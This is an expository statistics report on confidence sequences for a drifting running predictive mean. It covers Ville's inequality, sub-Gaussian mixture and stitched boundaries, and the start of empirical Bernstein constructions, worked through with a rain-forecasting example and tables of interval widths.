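# Confidence sequences for the running predictive mean: how they are built and how fast they narrow

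## What is being estimated, and what the guarantee says

A confidence sequence is a series of intervals, one for each sample size, that all contain their targets at once with a probability the analyst chooses in advance, usually 95%. Statisticians use confidence sequences when data arrive one observation at a time and someone checks the results along the way, as in online experiments, clinical trials and forecast scoring. An ordinary 95% confidence interval is unsuitable for repeated checks because its guarantee covers only a single look at a sample size fixed beforehand. The target in this report is an average of expected values that may change from one observation to the next.

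### The running predictive mean

Take a forecaster who states every evening a probability of rain for the next day. Write X_t for the outcome on day t, equal to 1 if it rains and 0 if it stays dry. Before day t begins the forecaster already has some information: the outcomes of days 1 to t − 1, and perhaps pressure readings and radar images as well. Call this stock of information F_{t−1}. It grows from day to day and nothing drops out of it; probabilists call such a growing record a filtration. The conditional mean of X_t is its expected value given that record, E[X_t | F_{t−1}], which for a rain outcome is just the probability of rain as of the evening before. The running predictive mean averages these values up to the present:

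μ_t = (1/t) · Σ_{i≤t} E[X_i | F_{i−1}]

We observe the sample mean X̄_t, here the fraction of wet days so far, but not μ_t. The two differ by the average surprise, X̄_t − μ_t = S_t / t, where S_t is the sum of the surprises X_i − E[X_i | F_{i−1}]. Each surprise has mean zero given the past, whatever the weather was doing, so the sample mean can estimate μ_t even as μ_t changes.

Suppose the conditional probabilities of rain on three successive days are 0.2, 0.4 and 0.9, the forecaster announces 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8, and it rains on days 2 and 3. Four different numbers are relevant here, and a confidence sequence for μ_t covers only one of them.

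| Quantity | Value after day 3 | Does the guarantee apply? |
|---|---|---|
| Running predictive mean, μ_3 | 0.5 | Yes |
| Latest conditional mean | 0.9 | No |
| Average of the forecasts issued | 0.6 | No |
| Next outcome, X_4 | 0 or 1 | No |

The latest conditional mean can be far from μ_t. If the rain probability is 0.1 for 365 days and then 0.9 for a week, μ_t is still only about 0.115, so a narrow interval around that figure doesn't help someone decide whether to carry an umbrella. The average of the issued forecasts needs no interval, since anyone can compute it. A persistent gap between that average and μ_t means that the forecaster is biased, so it is useful to check whether the average falls inside the interval for μ_t. The next outcome needs a prediction interval, which for a yes-or-no event would often have to include both answers. Bayesian writers also use "predictive mean" for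 the mean of a model's distribution for the next observation. In a normal example from Fong, Holmes and Walker (2021), *Martingale posterior distributions*, it equals the posterior mean and is 1.84 after ten draws from a population whose mean is 2.

### Which past, and how little it takes

The value of μ_t depends on what goes into the record. Suppose a weather front arrives on half of all nights, independently of every other night, and that rain follows with probability 0.9 if there is a front and 0.1 if there is none. For an observer who sees only past outcomes, the conditional mean is 0.5 every day, so μ_t is always 0.5. For an observer who can also see fronts on radar, the conditional mean is 0.9 on nights with a front and 0.1 on other nights, so if fronts came on seven of the first ten nights, μ_10 is 0.66. Both values are correct because they average different conditional means of the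 same outcomes. At the extreme, if the record settled each outcome in advance, each conditional mean would equal the outcome and μ_t would equal the sample mean.

Both conventions occur in the literature. Chugg and Ramdas (2025), in *Closed-form empirical Bernstein confidence sequences for scalars and matrices*, condition on past outcomes only. Howard, Ramdas and colleagues (2021), in *Time-uniform, nonparametric, nonasymptotic confidence sequences*, allow any record that contains the outcomes. Students of forecasts usually want this wider version because the record can then include the forecasts. If the only assumption is that outcomes lie in a known range, the same numerical interval can serve the observer with radar and the one without, each at the 95% level, because the range is the same under either record. The mean being estimated has a different meaning for each observer, because it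 is conditioned on that observer's record.

For μ_t to be defined, Chugg and Ramdas require only that each conditional mean exist. The days need not be independent, and the rain probability need not be stable or return to any long-run level. Howard and colleagues note that μ_t may even be random. It is random for the observer with radar, whose average depends on how many fronts arrive. When the observations are independent and share a mean μ, μ_t = μ at every t, and the problem reduces to the usual one of estimating a mean.

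To build an interval for μ_t that holds at every finite sample size, we must know something about the observations in advance. The range is enough for bounded data, but for unbounded data, Chugg and Ramdas point out that we need an upper bound on some moment or on the tails.

### One look or any number of looks

Let C_t be the interval computed after t observations and let α be the permitted error, say 0.05. A fixed-time interval satisfies

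for every t: P(μ_t ∈ C_t) ≥ 1 − α

and a confidence sequence satisfies

P(for every t: μ_t ∈ C_t) ≥ 1 − α

The phrase "for every t" has moved inside the probability. Imagine 1,000 possible histories of the same forecaster. With fixed-time intervals about 50 of them may contain a miss on day 100 and about 50 a miss on day 200, and these need not be the same 50. With a confidence sequence, no more than about 50 of the histories contain a miss on any day whatever. (Some sequences begin only at a starting time t₀, and the guarantee then runs from t₀ onwards.)

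An analyst reports only one interval, at the moment of stopping. If the analyst may stop by any rule, requiring coverage at that moment is equivalent to requiring the time-uniform guarantee. A stopping time is a rule that uses only the data recorded so far to decide whether to stop, for example "stop once the interval excludes 0.5". Ramdas (2018) proves the equivalence in a few lines in the lecture notes *Confidence sequences*. Let A_t be the event that C_t does not contain μ_t.

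- Suppose the chance of a miss on any day at all is at most α. Whatever day T the analyst ends up reporting, a miss on day T is a miss on some day, so its probability is also at most α.
- Suppose instead that the chance of a miss is at most α at every stopping time. Let τ be the first day on which a miss occurs, or infinity if there is none. A miss at τ happens exactly when a miss happens on some day, so the chance of ever missing is at most α too.

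No analyst could follow the rule τ, because μ_t is hidden. But τ is still a stopping time, because the record up to day t determines whether C_t has missed μ_t. The argument in the first direction does not require T to be a stopping time, so the guarantee also holds for days chosen in hindsight. An analyst can look back over a whole year, pick the date with the most striking interval, and still have 95% coverage.

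Ordinary intervals fail badly when they are recomputed as data arrive. In a simulation by Howard and colleagues, each observation was +1 or −1 with equal probability, so the true mean was zero. They computed 95% intervals by several methods along one run of 100,000 draws, then used 10,000 replications to estimate the chance that each method had missed zero at least once by a given sample size. For the textbook interval based on the central limit theorem, that chance rises past 5% and keeps rising. The fixed-time interval from Hoeffding's inequality is more cautious and uses no normal approximation, but it too is valid at only one sample size at a time, and its chance of having missed zero also rises past 5%, more slowly. For the two confidence sequences in the comparison, the chance stays within 5%. One of them is built from a straight-line bound on S_t, and its width never shrinks to zero.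 The other uses a curved bound (a mixture boundary, which averages over a tuning parameter), and its width does shrink to zero.

Using a larger constant than 1.96 would only delay the failure. For independent draws with variance one, the law of the iterated logarithm implies that S_t returns infinitely often to near √(2t log log t), whereas the textbook interval allows for only 1.96√t. At t = 100,000 the former is already 2.21√t, and the multiple grows without limit. An analyst who keeps checking forever is therefore certain to see the textbook interval exclude the true mean eventually. Ramdas (2025), in *Game-theoretic statistics & sequential anytime-valid inference (SAVI)*, notes that, as a consequence, with probability one no value lies in all the fixed-time intervals for a constant mean, so the intervals are inconsistent with one another.

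Howard and colleagues also simulated a randomized experiment in which the target was the average treatment effect among the units enrolled so far, which changes with every new unit. In a single run, the fixed-sample bounds still missed the target at many sample sizes. Their confidence sequence was about twice as wide as those bounds between 100 and 100,000 observations. For the simpler problem of a sub-Gaussian mean (one whose observations have tails no heavier than a normal variable's), they found a bound that stays within a factor of two of the textbook width over five orders of magnitude in sample size. The extra width seems modest given that it allows unlimited looks at the data, but it has no benefit for someone who will look only once.

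If the mean is constant and every interval so far contains it, their intersection does too. The analyst can then report the intersection, which is never wider than the latest interval and may be much narrower. This popular refinement fails when the mean drifts. An interval of 0.15 to 0.25 on day 100 and one of 0.40 to 0.46 on day 1,000 may both contain their target means, but their intersection is empty. Howard and colleagues advise reporting the intervals without intersecting them in that case. They also discuss a commercial testing platform that treats an empty intersection as a signal to discard the old data and start again, and object that its users can go overnight from a very precise estimate to knowing almost nothing.

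### Ville's inequality

The tool behind nearly all modern confidence sequences comes from the theory of fair games. A martingale is a process whose expected next value, given the past, equals its present value. A supermartingale may also tend downwards: E[M_t | F_{t−1}] ≤ M_{t−1}. A gambler's money at a fair table is a martingale, and at a real casino it is a supermartingale. Ville's inequality concerns a supermartingale that starts at 1 and never goes negative:

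P(M_t ≥ 1/α for some t) ≤ α

A gambler who starts with one dollar, bets only at fair or unfavourable odds and cannot go into debt has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching twenty dollars, no matter how long they play.

To prove it, let the gambler walk away at the first moment τ at which M_t reaches 1/α, or at time n if that has not happened by then. No rule for leaving by a fixed deadline can raise the expected value of a supermartingale, so the expected final sum is at most 1. In the histories where τ ≤ n the final sum is at least 1/α, and in all the others it is at least zero. Hence

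1 ≥ E[M_{min(τ, n)}] ≥ (1/α) · P(τ ≤ n)

and P(τ ≤ n) ≤ α. The right-hand side does not contain n, so the bound still holds as n grows without limit, which is the claim.

At a single time, the same reasoning is Markov's inequality. *Martingale Methods for Sequential Estimation of Convex Functionals and Divergences* (2021) explains that the bound extends to an infinite horizon because the process is nonnegative and its expected value never rises, and the proof uses both properties. Processes that tend upwards do not generally have such a bound.

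### From the inequality to an interval

*Gambling-Based Confidence Sequences for Bounded Random Vectors* (2024) gives a general recipe for turning Ville's inequality into a confidence sequence by test inversion. For each candidate value m, we construct a nonnegative process that starts at 1 and would be a supermartingale if m were the true value. After each observation, the confidence set C_t consists of the candidates whose process is below 1/α. C_t excludes the true value only when that value's process has reached 1/α, and by Ville's inequality the probability that this ever happens is at most α. Even with infinitely many candidates, no correction for their number is necessary, because only the true value's process can cause an error. The processes for the false values affect only the width of the interval, which narrows sooner when they grow faster.

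The usual way to build such a process is to multiply nonnegative factors. As *Catoni-style confidence sequences for heavy-tailed mean estimation* (2022) notes, the running product is a supermartingale whenever each factor has expected value at most 1 given the past. In the rain example, assume for now that the probability of rain is the same every day. For candidate m, the factor is 0.5/m after a wet day and 0.5/(1 − m) after a dry one. The product is the likelihood ratio of a fifty-fifty chance of rain against m. If m is the true probability, the expected factor is m · 0.5/m + (1 − m) · 0.5/(1 − m) = 1, which meets the condition. For m = 0.2, each wet day multiplies the process by 2.5, so four wet days in a row bring it to about 39. That is above 1/0.05 = 20, so 0.2 is excluded. For m = 0.4, the same four days give about 2.4, so 0.4 remains, as does every candidate above roughly 0.24. The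 fifty-fifty alternative is arbitrary. A different one would change which candidates remain and could make the interval much wider or narrower, but the guarantee would still hold.

That argument requires the probability to be constant. The expected factor for m is 1 on a day when the conditional mean equals m, but on other days it can exceed 1. For m = 0.4, a day with a rain probability of 0.6 has an expected factor of 0.6 · 0.5/0.4 + 0.4 · 0.5/0.6, or about 1.08. If the probability alternates between 0.2 and 0.6, it averages 0.4 over each pair of days, but the product for 0.4 is not a supermartingale, so Ville's inequality does not apply to it. When the probability drifts, the factors would have to use each day's conditional mean, which cannot be recovered from the average. Methods that bet against each candidate mean multiply factors in the same way, so they need a constant mean for the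 same reason.

To follow a drifting μ_t one needs a process in which the conditional means appear only through their sum. Howard and colleagues build on processes of the form

exp{λS_t − ψ(λ)V_t}

where λ is a tuning number, V_t measures the variability accumulated so far, and the function ψ reflects how heavy the tails are. Since S_t = Σ_{i≤t} X_i − tμ_t, the conditional means enter through μ_t and nothing else, provided V_t does not bring them back in. At each t one can put a candidate m in place of μ_t, keep the candidates for which the expression is below 1/α, and be sure that the true μ_t is among the survivors at all times with probability at least 1 − α. An upper bound on S_t obtained this way gives a lower limit for μ_t. Repeating the argument with −X_t in place of X_t gives the upper limit, and the analyst divides α between the two.

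Conversely, a confidence sequence gives a test. The test rejects the hypothesis that a constant mean equals m as soon as m leaves C_t, and its chance of ever rejecting a true hypothesis is at most α. If the intervals shrink to zero width around the truth, the test eventually rejects every false value, and statisticians call it a test of power one. The process that is compared with 1/α is also useful on its own as a measure of evidence. It is an example of an e-process, a nonnegative measure of evidence whose expected value under the hypothesis is at most 1 no matter when one stops. *Hypothesis testing with e-values* (2024) treats such measures as the basic objects and derives tests and intervals from them.

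### Origins

Jean Ville published his inequality in 1939, in work that brought martingales to the centre of probability theory. *Hypothesis testing with e-values* reports that he did not have statistical inference in mind. Abraham Wald developed sequential testing with likelihood ratios in the 1940s, and Paulson (1969), in *Sequential Interval Estimation for the Means of Normal Populations*, credits a chapter of Wald's book with the first confidence sequences. Most later writers start with Donald Darling and Herbert Robbins, who in 1967 defined confidence sequences and gave them for means, variances and medians. Robbins (1970), in *Statistical Methods Related to the Law of the Iterated Logarithm*, combined Ville's inequality with likelihood ratios, and Kirschner, Krause and colleagues (2025), in *Confidence Estimation via Sequential Likelihood Mixing*, regard that paper as the foundation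 of later work. Tze Leung Lai extended the method in 1976 to exponential families, which include the normal, binomial and Poisson models. In the 1980s Christopher Jennison and Bruce Turnbull developed "repeated confidence intervals", mainly for studies with a finite horizon. The names "always-valid" and "anytime" intervals came later, with online experiments and machine learning. Much of the early work assumed a parametric model. The revival from about 2018, in which Howard and colleagues had a large part, extended the same supermartingale argument to data for which the analyst knows only a range or a bound on the tails.

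## Intervals from a known range: the sub-Gaussian construction

If every observation lies between 0 and 1, the range alone is enough to build a confidence sequence for μ_t. Rain outcomes and many forecast scores meet this condition without a model of the weather. The construction uses the process exp{λS_t − ψ(λ)V_t} from the previous section, with ψ(λ) = λ²/2 and V_t = t/4. Both choices come from a lemma that Wassily Hoeffding published in 1963.

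### Hoeffding's lemma

Let X lie in [0, 1] and have mean p. Then for every real number λ, positive or negative,

E[exp{λ(X − p)}] ≤ exp(λ²/8)

For a normal variable with variance σ², the left-hand side equals exp(λ²σ²/2). The lemma therefore bounds the left-hand side for X by its value for a normal variable with variance 1/4, so statisticians call X sub-Gaussian with variance proxy 1/4.

To prove it, let K(λ) be the logarithm of the left-hand side. Then K(0) = 0, and K′(0) = 0 because X − p has mean zero. The second derivative K″(λ) is the variance X would have if we reweighted its distribution by exp(λX) and rescaled the total to 1. After reweighting, X still lies in [0, 1], so it is never more than 1/2 from the midpoint and its variance is at most 1/4. Integrating K″ ≤ 1/4 twice from 0 gives K(λ) ≤ λ²/8.

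The lemma applies equally to the distribution of X_t given the record F_{t−1}. Write p_t for the conditional mean E[X_t | F_{t−1}] and define

M_t(λ) = exp{λ Σ_{i≤t}(X_i − p_i) − λ²t/8}

Each new observation multiplies this process by exp{λ(X_t − p_t) − λ²/8}. Given the past, that factor has expected value at most 1, so M_t(λ) is a nonnegative supermartingale that starts at 1, and Ville's inequality applies.

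This argument also holds when p_t changes over time. The likelihood-ratio process in the previous section failed when the rain probability alternated between 0.2 and 0.6. Here, with λ = 1, the expected factor is 0.971 on a day with probability 0.2 and 0.984 on a day with probability 0.6, and it is at most 1 for any other probability. The penalty λ²/8 is large enough for every possible conditional mean, so we don't need to know its value on each day. Any bound on S_t, divided by t, therefore gives a half-width for μ_t.

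*Comparing Sequential Forecasters* (Choe and Ramdas, 2023) applies the same one-line argument to the difference between two forecasters' scores, whose expected value may change from one forecast to the next. For a range of length L, the penalty becomes λ²L²/8 and every half-width below is multiplied by L. Score differences often lie between −1 and 1, in which case L = 2 and the half-widths double.

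Several methods turn M_t(λ) into an interval. They all have the same guarantee but differ in how they set λ and in the sample sizes at which the interval is narrow.

### A share of the error for every sample size

At a single sample size, Markov's inequality gives P(S_t ≥ x) ≤ exp(−λx + λ²t/8) for any λ > 0. The right-hand side is smallest at λ = 4x/t, where it equals exp(−2x²/t). This is Hoeffding's inequality. Allowing an error of α/2 on each side, we get the fixed-time interval

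X̄_t ± √(log(2/α) / (2t))

which Waudby-Smith and Ramdas (2022), in *Estimating means of bounded random variables by betting*, take as the classical starting point for bounded data. With α = 0.05 its half-width is 0.043 at t = 1,000. It is the natural benchmark, since it uses the same information about the data but permits only one look.

The most direct way to cover all sample sizes is to give each its own small share of the error. Since the sum of 1/t² over all t is π²/6, the shares α_t = 6α/(π²t²) add up to α. The probability that at least one of many events occurs is at most the sum of their probabilities (the union bound), so the intervals

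X̄_t ± √(log(π²t²/(3α)) / (2t))

all hold together with probability at least 1 − α. At t = 1,000 the half-width is 0.095, more than twice the benchmark.

Most of that extra width is unnecessary, because the union bound adds the chances of a miss at t = 1,000 and at t = 1,001 as though the two never happened together. S_t changes by at most 1 from one observation to the next, while for a fair coin its typical size after 1,000 tosses is about 16, so a miss at one of these sample sizes usually comes with a miss at the other. The method still allots a separate share of α to each sample size, and the share at t = 1,000 is about six ten-millionths of α.

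*Drift-to-Action Controllers* (Lamaakal, Yahyati and colleagues, 2026) still uses this method, in a system that decides when a deployed machine-learning model needs correction. The system checks a random sample of recent cases and computes an upper limit for the model's current error rate. The paper splits the permitted error over the possible numbers of checked cases and then again over successive time windows. With a total permitted error of 0.05, its formula adds a margin of about 0.37 to the observed error rate when the system has checked 100 cases in the thousandth window. A one-sided Hoeffding limit for a single look would add 0.12. The paper calls the method stitching, but most writers reserve that name for the more efficient construction described below.

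### One value of λ: a straight line

Ville's inequality covers all sample sizes at once, so there is no need to divide the error among them. Fix one λ > 0 before any data arrive. The probability that M_t(λ) ever reaches 2/α is at most α/2. Taking logarithms, we find that with probability at least 1 − α/2, at every t,

S_t < log(2/α)/λ + λt/8

The right-hand side is a straight line in t. The same argument with −λ bounds S_t from below, and dividing by t gives the half-width

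log(2/α)/(λt) + λ/8

The best choice for a particular sample size m is λ = √(8 log(2/α)/m). The half-width at t = m is then √(log(2/α)/(2m)), the same as for the fixed-time interval. For m = 1,000, λ ≈ 0.172 and the half-width is 0.043. An analyst who had planned a single look after 1,000 observations could use this line instead and also look at any other time, without widening the interval at the planned look.

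*Time-uniform Chernoff bounds via nonnegative supermartingales* (Howard, Ramdas and colleagues, 2018) makes this point with an inequality that David Blackwell published in 1997. Blackwell's line passes through Hoeffding's bound at time m and has the same error probability, but it also limits S_t at all other times. A better proof could not lower the line in general, because for Brownian motion, the continuous-time counterpart of a fair random walk, the corresponding formula gives the exact probability of ever crossing it.

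A line tuned to m observations gives wider intervals at other sample sizes than a line tuned to those sizes would. If h is the half-width at m, then the half-width at t is (h/2)(1 + m/t). For the line tuned to 1,000 observations, the half-width is 0.236 at t = 100 and 0.024 at t = 10,000, and it never falls below 0.021 however long the forecaster continues. A smaller λ lowers that floor, which is λ/8, but widens the early intervals.

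### Many values of λ: the normal mixture

No single λ suits all sample sizes, but averaging M_t(λ) over many values of λ can work reasonably well at most of them. Suppose a gambler divides one dollar among many accounts, each with its own fixed λ, and never moves money between them. M_t(λ) is the growth of each dollar placed in the account that uses λ. Because no account is expected to grow, their total is not expected to grow either. The average of these supermartingales, weighted by each account's share of the first dollar, is therefore also a nonnegative supermartingale that starts at 1, provided that the analyst fixes the weights in advance.

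Waudby-Smith and Ramdas trace this method of mixtures to Ville's thesis of 1939 and to Wald. The version with normal weights is usually credited to Robbins. Let λ have a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1/ρ, where ρ is a positive number to be chosen, and write V = t/4, so that λ²t/8 = λ²V/2. The average is

∫ exp(λS_t − λ²V/2) · √(ρ/2π) · exp(−ρλ²/2) dλ

Completing the square in the exponent gives

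λS_t − λ²(V + ρ)/2 = S_t²/(2(V + ρ)) − ((V + ρ)/2) · (λ − S_t/(V + ρ))²

The first term on the right does not involve λ and comes out of the integral. What remains is the integral of a normal curve with variance 1/(V + ρ), so the average equals

√(ρ/(V + ρ)) · exp{S_t² / (2(V + ρ))}

By Ville's inequality, the probability that this ever reaches 1/α is at most α. As long as it stays below 1/α, S_t² is less than (V + ρ) log((V + ρ)/(α²ρ)). Dividing by t, we obtain the half-width

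(1/t) · √((V + ρ) · log((V + ρ)/(α²ρ))), with V = t/4

The weights cover both negative and positive values of λ, so the result bounds S_t above and below without halving α. Unlike the straight line's half-width, this one shrinks to zero, behaving like √(log t / t) for large t, up to a constant factor.

Sometimes only one direction matters, for example when the analyst wants a lower limit for the frequency of rain and no upper limit. Averaging over positive λ alone gives a slightly tighter bound. Howard and colleagues provide a closed form that is very close to the exact one:

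(1/t) · √(2(V + ρ) · log(1 + (1/(2α)) · √((V + ρ)/ρ)))

With α = 0.05 and ρ = 31.5, the distance from the sample mean to the limit at t = 1,000 is 0.044, compared with 0.048 for the two-sided interval.

### Choosing ρ

The number ρ determines which values of λ receive most of the weight. A large ρ concentrates the weights near zero, and values of λ near zero work best at large sample sizes. With ρ = 31.5, the standard deviation of the weights is 1/√31.5, or 0.178, close to 0.172, the best λ for a single line at t = 1,000.

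For the exact choice, set x = V/ρ. The square of the bound on S_t, divided by V, is (1 + 1/x) · log((1 + x)/α²). Setting its derivative to zero gives

x = log((1 + x)/α²)

The same equation gives both the ρ that makes the interval narrowest at a given sample size and the sample size at which a given ρ performs best relative to √V. Howard and colleagues write the solution with a special function, but a few rounds of substitution on a calculator are enough to find it. For α = 0.05 the solution is x ≈ 8.21, so the best ρ for a given sample size is V/8.21, or about t/33.

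For t = 1,000, the optimum is ρ = 30.4. A value of 31.5 is best at about t = 1,035, but using it at t = 1,000 changes the half-width by less than 0.00001. Larger errors in ρ widen the interval more, but mainly when they are in one direction.

| Sample size used for tuning | ρ | Half-width at t = 100 | At t = 1,000 | At t = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3.04 | 0.152 | 0.051 | 0.0178 |
| About 1,000 | 31.5 | 0.193 | 0.048 | 0.0162 |
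| 10,000 | 304 | 0.447 | 0.060 | 0.0152 |

An interval tuned for 100 observations is about 17% wider at 10,000 observations than one from the best mixture for that size. Tuning for 10,000 and stopping at 100 gives an interval almost three times as wide as necessary, which is practically useless. Howard and colleagues therefore advise guessing low when the relevant sample size is uncertain. In units of √V, their mixture bound is about 3.0 at its best sample size and only 3.6 at a hundred times that size.

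The analyst must choose ρ before seeing the data. If the analyst were allowed to re-tune ρ at every look, the half-width would always be about 3.04/(2√t), a fixed multiple of 1/√t. The law of the iterated logarithm rules out such an interval, as it did the textbook one.

The mixture boundary can't be lowered everywhere using the sub-Gaussian property alone. Howard and colleagues show that for any exact one-sided mixture boundary, some sub-Gaussian processes cross it with probability arbitrarily close to α. If the boundary were lower everywhere, some of these processes would cross it with probability above α. Bounded observations are only part of the sub-Gaussian class, however, and a boundary designed for them can use more information.

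### Stitching lines together

Another way to overcome the limits of a single line is to use a different line for each stretch of time. For a chosen η > 1, epoch k consists of the sample sizes from η^(k−1) up to but not including η^k, for k = 1, 2, 3 and so on. With η = 2, the epochs begin at 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 observations. The epochs grow longer, so there are few of them, and a union bound over epochs loosens the bound far less than one over individual sample sizes.

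Give epoch k the error

α_k = α / (ζ(s) · k^s)

where s > 1 and ζ(s) is the sum of k^(−s) over all k, which makes the shares add up to α. Write r_k = log(2/α_k). Within the epoch, use the upper and lower lines from the single-λ method with error α_k/2 each, and tune them to the epoch's geometric centre c_k = η^(k−1/2) by setting λ_k = √(8r_k/c_k). The height of the upper line is then

r_k/λ_k + λ_k t/8 = √(r_k t/8) · (√(c_k/t) + √(t/c_k))

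The last bracket equals 2 at the centre of the epoch and is largest at the two ends, where it is η^(1/4) + η^(−1/4). To remove k from the formula, note that η^(k−1) ≤ t implies k ≤ log(ηt)/log η. Therefore r_k is at most

r(t) = s · log log(ηt) + log(2ζ(s) / (α(log η)^s))

and a valid half-width at every t ≥ 1 is

(η^(1/4) + η^(−1/4)) · √(r(t)/(8t))

For η = 2 and s = 1.4, the values that Howard and colleagues use as their main example, this is roughly

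0.85 · √((log log(2t) + 0.72 · log(10.4/α)) / t)

The sample size now appears inside the root only through a double logarithm, which grows extremely slowly.

A larger η divides the error probability among fewer epochs by a given t, but the lines follow the curve less closely. With η = 2, the line is at most 1.5% too high, and t = 1,000 falls in the tenth epoch. With η = 10, t = 1,000 falls in the fourth epoch, but the line is 17% too high at the ends of an epoch. With η = 1.1, the lines follow the curve almost exactly, but t = 1,000 is already in epoch 73. A larger s assigns more of the error probability to early epochs and leaves less for later ones.

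A stitched bound that starts with the first observation assigns much of its error probability α to times before anyone is likely to stop. With η = 2 and s = 1.4, about two thirds of α goes to the epochs before t = 512. If the analyst will not report anything before t = 1,000, the first epoch can begin there. The formula for r(t) then uses t/1,000 in place of t, and the half-width at t = 1,000 falls from 0.065 to 0.050.

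The same lines can also be combined without a union bound, by giving each process M_t(λ_k) the weight α_k/α and adding them up. Each upper line is now drawn with error α_k rather than α_k/2. If S_t reaches any of these lines, the corresponding term alone is at least 1/α, so the sum is too. The boundary based on the sum is therefore never higher than the lowest line. It has no closed form, but it is quick to compute, and Howard and colleagues report that a discrete mixture of this kind performs slightly better than stitching.

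### The widths in one example

Suppose α = 0.05 and the analyst expects to look mainly when there are around 1,000 observations. The straight line then has λ = 0.172 and the mixture has ρ = 31.5. The stitched bound uses η = 2 and s = 1.4 and starts at the first observation.

| Method | Half-width at t = 100 | At t = 1,000 | At t = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed-time Hoeffding interval (one look only) | 0.136 | 0.043 | 0.0136 |
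| Union bound over sample sizes | 0.259 | 0.095 | 0.0336 |
| Straight line | 0.236 | 0.043 | 0.0236 |
| Normal mixture | 0.193 | 0.048 | 0.0162 |
| Stitched bound | 0.199 | 0.065 | 0.0210 |

Suppose it has rained on 320 of the first 1,000 days, and the forecaster's announced probabilities average 0.38. The mixture interval for μ_t runs from 0.272 to 0.368. The average forecast lies above it, which is evidence that the forecaster has overstated the chance of rain. The stitched interval, from 0.255 to 0.385, contains 0.38, as does the union-bound interval. None of these methods requires the probability of rain to be constant, so it may have changed with the seasons.

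An analyst must either choose one method or divide α among all of them before seeing the outcomes. Otherwise, reporting whichever interval is narrowest at the time would combine the methods' chances of error.

The mixture is 12% wider than the one-look interval at t = 1,000 and 19% wider at t = 10,000. The straight line is narrower than the mixture near the planned sample size but much wider at a tenth of that size or ten times it. The stitched bound is narrower than the mixture for the first 89 observations, when both are too wide to be of much use. The mixture is then narrower until about t = 92 million, or roughly 250,000 years of daily forecasts. Starting the stitched bound at t = 1,000 reduces that only to about t = 16 million.

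Howard and colleagues reach the same practical conclusion by tuning each boundary for an early time and comparing them. The normal mixture stayed lower than the stitched bound over about three orders of magnitude in sample size. They argue that few experiments need a wider range. Many online experiments run for at least a week, to cover the weekly cycle, and very few last longer than 100 weeks. They do not recommend the stitched bound in practice unless a simple closed form is essential. Its slower growth matters more in theoretical work, which often focuses on the limiting rate.

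### Width without regard to the variance

The half-widths depend only on t, α and the range, so everything in the table could have been computed before the first day of rain. The outcomes affect only the centre of the interval. This makes planning easy, but the intervals are no narrower when the outcomes turn out to be highly predictable.

Hoeffding's lemma allows for a variance of 1/4, which a variable in [0, 1] attains only if it is 0 or 1 with equal probability. In simulations of 100,000 independent draws, repeated 1,000 times, Howard and colleagues found that the normal mixture based on the range did well for a fair coin but was far too wide for an event with probability 0.01. Such an event has a variance of 0.0099, so its standard deviation is about a fifth of the one the lemma allows for.

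For flash floods that occur on 1% of days, the mixture interval after 1,000 days and ten floods runs from zero to 0.058, an upper limit nearly six times the observed frequency. If floods continue at that rate, the lower limit stays at zero until almost day 29,000. But μ_t must be above zero once a flood has occurred, because it is an average of probabilities, and if they were all zero there would have been no flood.

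The problem also arises without rare events. Waudby-Smith and Ramdas illustrate their methods with draws from a distribution on [0, 1] that has mean 0.25 and a standard deviation of only 0.068, about a seventh of what the lemma allows for. Forecast scores can also vary little from day to day even though their possible range is wide. To take advantage of low variability, a bound has to replace t/4 with a measure of the observed variability, and the proof has to account for the randomness of that measure. Simply putting an estimated variance into the normal mixture made the intervals too narrow in the simulations with the 1% event, so they missed the true mean too often.

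## Intervals that learn the variance while the mean drifts

An empirical Bernstein interval replaces the fixed variance of 1/4 per observation with the variability observed so far. The name comes from Sergei Bernstein's inequality, which bounds a sum using its variance; "empirical" means that we estimate the variance from the data. Such an interval is hard to build because putting observed squares into a normal-type bound breaks the supermartingale, and because the squares we would like to use depend on the unknown conditional means.

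The flash floods of the previous section show the first obstacle. Suppose a flood has probability 0.01 every day. An upper limit for that probability comes from the surprises with their sign reversed, ξ = 0.01 − X, which is −0.99 on a flood day and 0.01 on a dry one. With λ = 0.9, the factor exp{λξ − λ²ξ²/2} equals 0.276 on a flood day and 1.0090 on a dry one, so its expected value is 1.0017. Over 1,000 days the expected value of the product grows to about 5.3, and Ville's inequality doesn't apply to it. The product grows slightly on each dry day, when the observed square is almost zero, and the penalty on the rare flood day is too small to offset that growth.

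### Fan's inequality

A larger penalty repairs this. Define

ψ_E(λ) = −log(1 − λ) − λ, for 0 ≤ λ < 1

which behaves like λ²/2 for small λ and grows without limit as λ approaches 1. It is the logarithm of E[exp(λY)] when Y is an exponential waiting time with mean 1, shifted to have mean zero, so bounds based on it carry the label sub-exponential. Fan's inequality holds for every λ in [0, 1) and every ξ ≥ −1:

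exp{λξ − ψ_E(λ)ξ²} ≤ 1 + λξ

It comes from a proof by Fan, Grama and Liu (2013), in *Exponential inequalities for martingales with applications*. The key is that the function

(log(1 + x) − x) / x²

increases with x for x > −1. (It equals minus the integral of s/(1 + sx) over s from 0 to 1, and the integrand falls as x rises.) Put x = λξ. Since ξ ≥ −1, x is at least −λ, so the function at x is at least its value at −λ, which is −ψ_E(λ)/λ². Multiplying by x² = λ²ξ² gives log(1 + λξ) − λξ ≥ −ψ_E(λ)ξ², and taking exponentials finishes the proof.

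The two sides are equal at ξ = −1, so no smaller function of λ could replace ψ_E. In the flood example, replacing the normal-type penalty with ψ_E(0.9) raises the penalty from 0.405 to 1.40 and lowers the expected factor to 0.9998.

Fan and colleagues used the inequality to bound the tail of a sum of surprises that are never below −1. The probability that the sum reaches x while the sum of squares is still at most v² is no more than (1 + x/v²)^(v²) · exp(−x). David Freedman's older inequality uses conditional variances instead of squares. The squares are closer to computable, but an analyst still can't compute them, because each surprise is X_i minus its unknown conditional mean.

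### A guess in place of the unknown mean

Setting ξ = X_i − p_i in Fan's inequality, where p_i is the conditional mean of X_i, and taking expectations gives a supermartingale with Σ(X_i − p_i)² as its measure of variability. One could still test each candidate value of a constant mean numerically, but this doesn't work for a drifting mean, because the sum of squares depends on every p_i separately and not just on their average.

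Howard and colleagues found that any guess will do in place of p_i, provided that it is predictable, meaning fixed before X_i arrives. Let X̂_i be a predictable guess in [0, 1], and let δ_i = X̂_i − p_i be its error as an estimate of the conditional mean. The difference X_i − X̂_i is never below −1, so Fan's inequality applies to it:

exp{λ(X_i − X̂_i) − ψ_E(λ)(X_i − X̂_i)²} ≤ 1 + λ(X_i − X̂_i)

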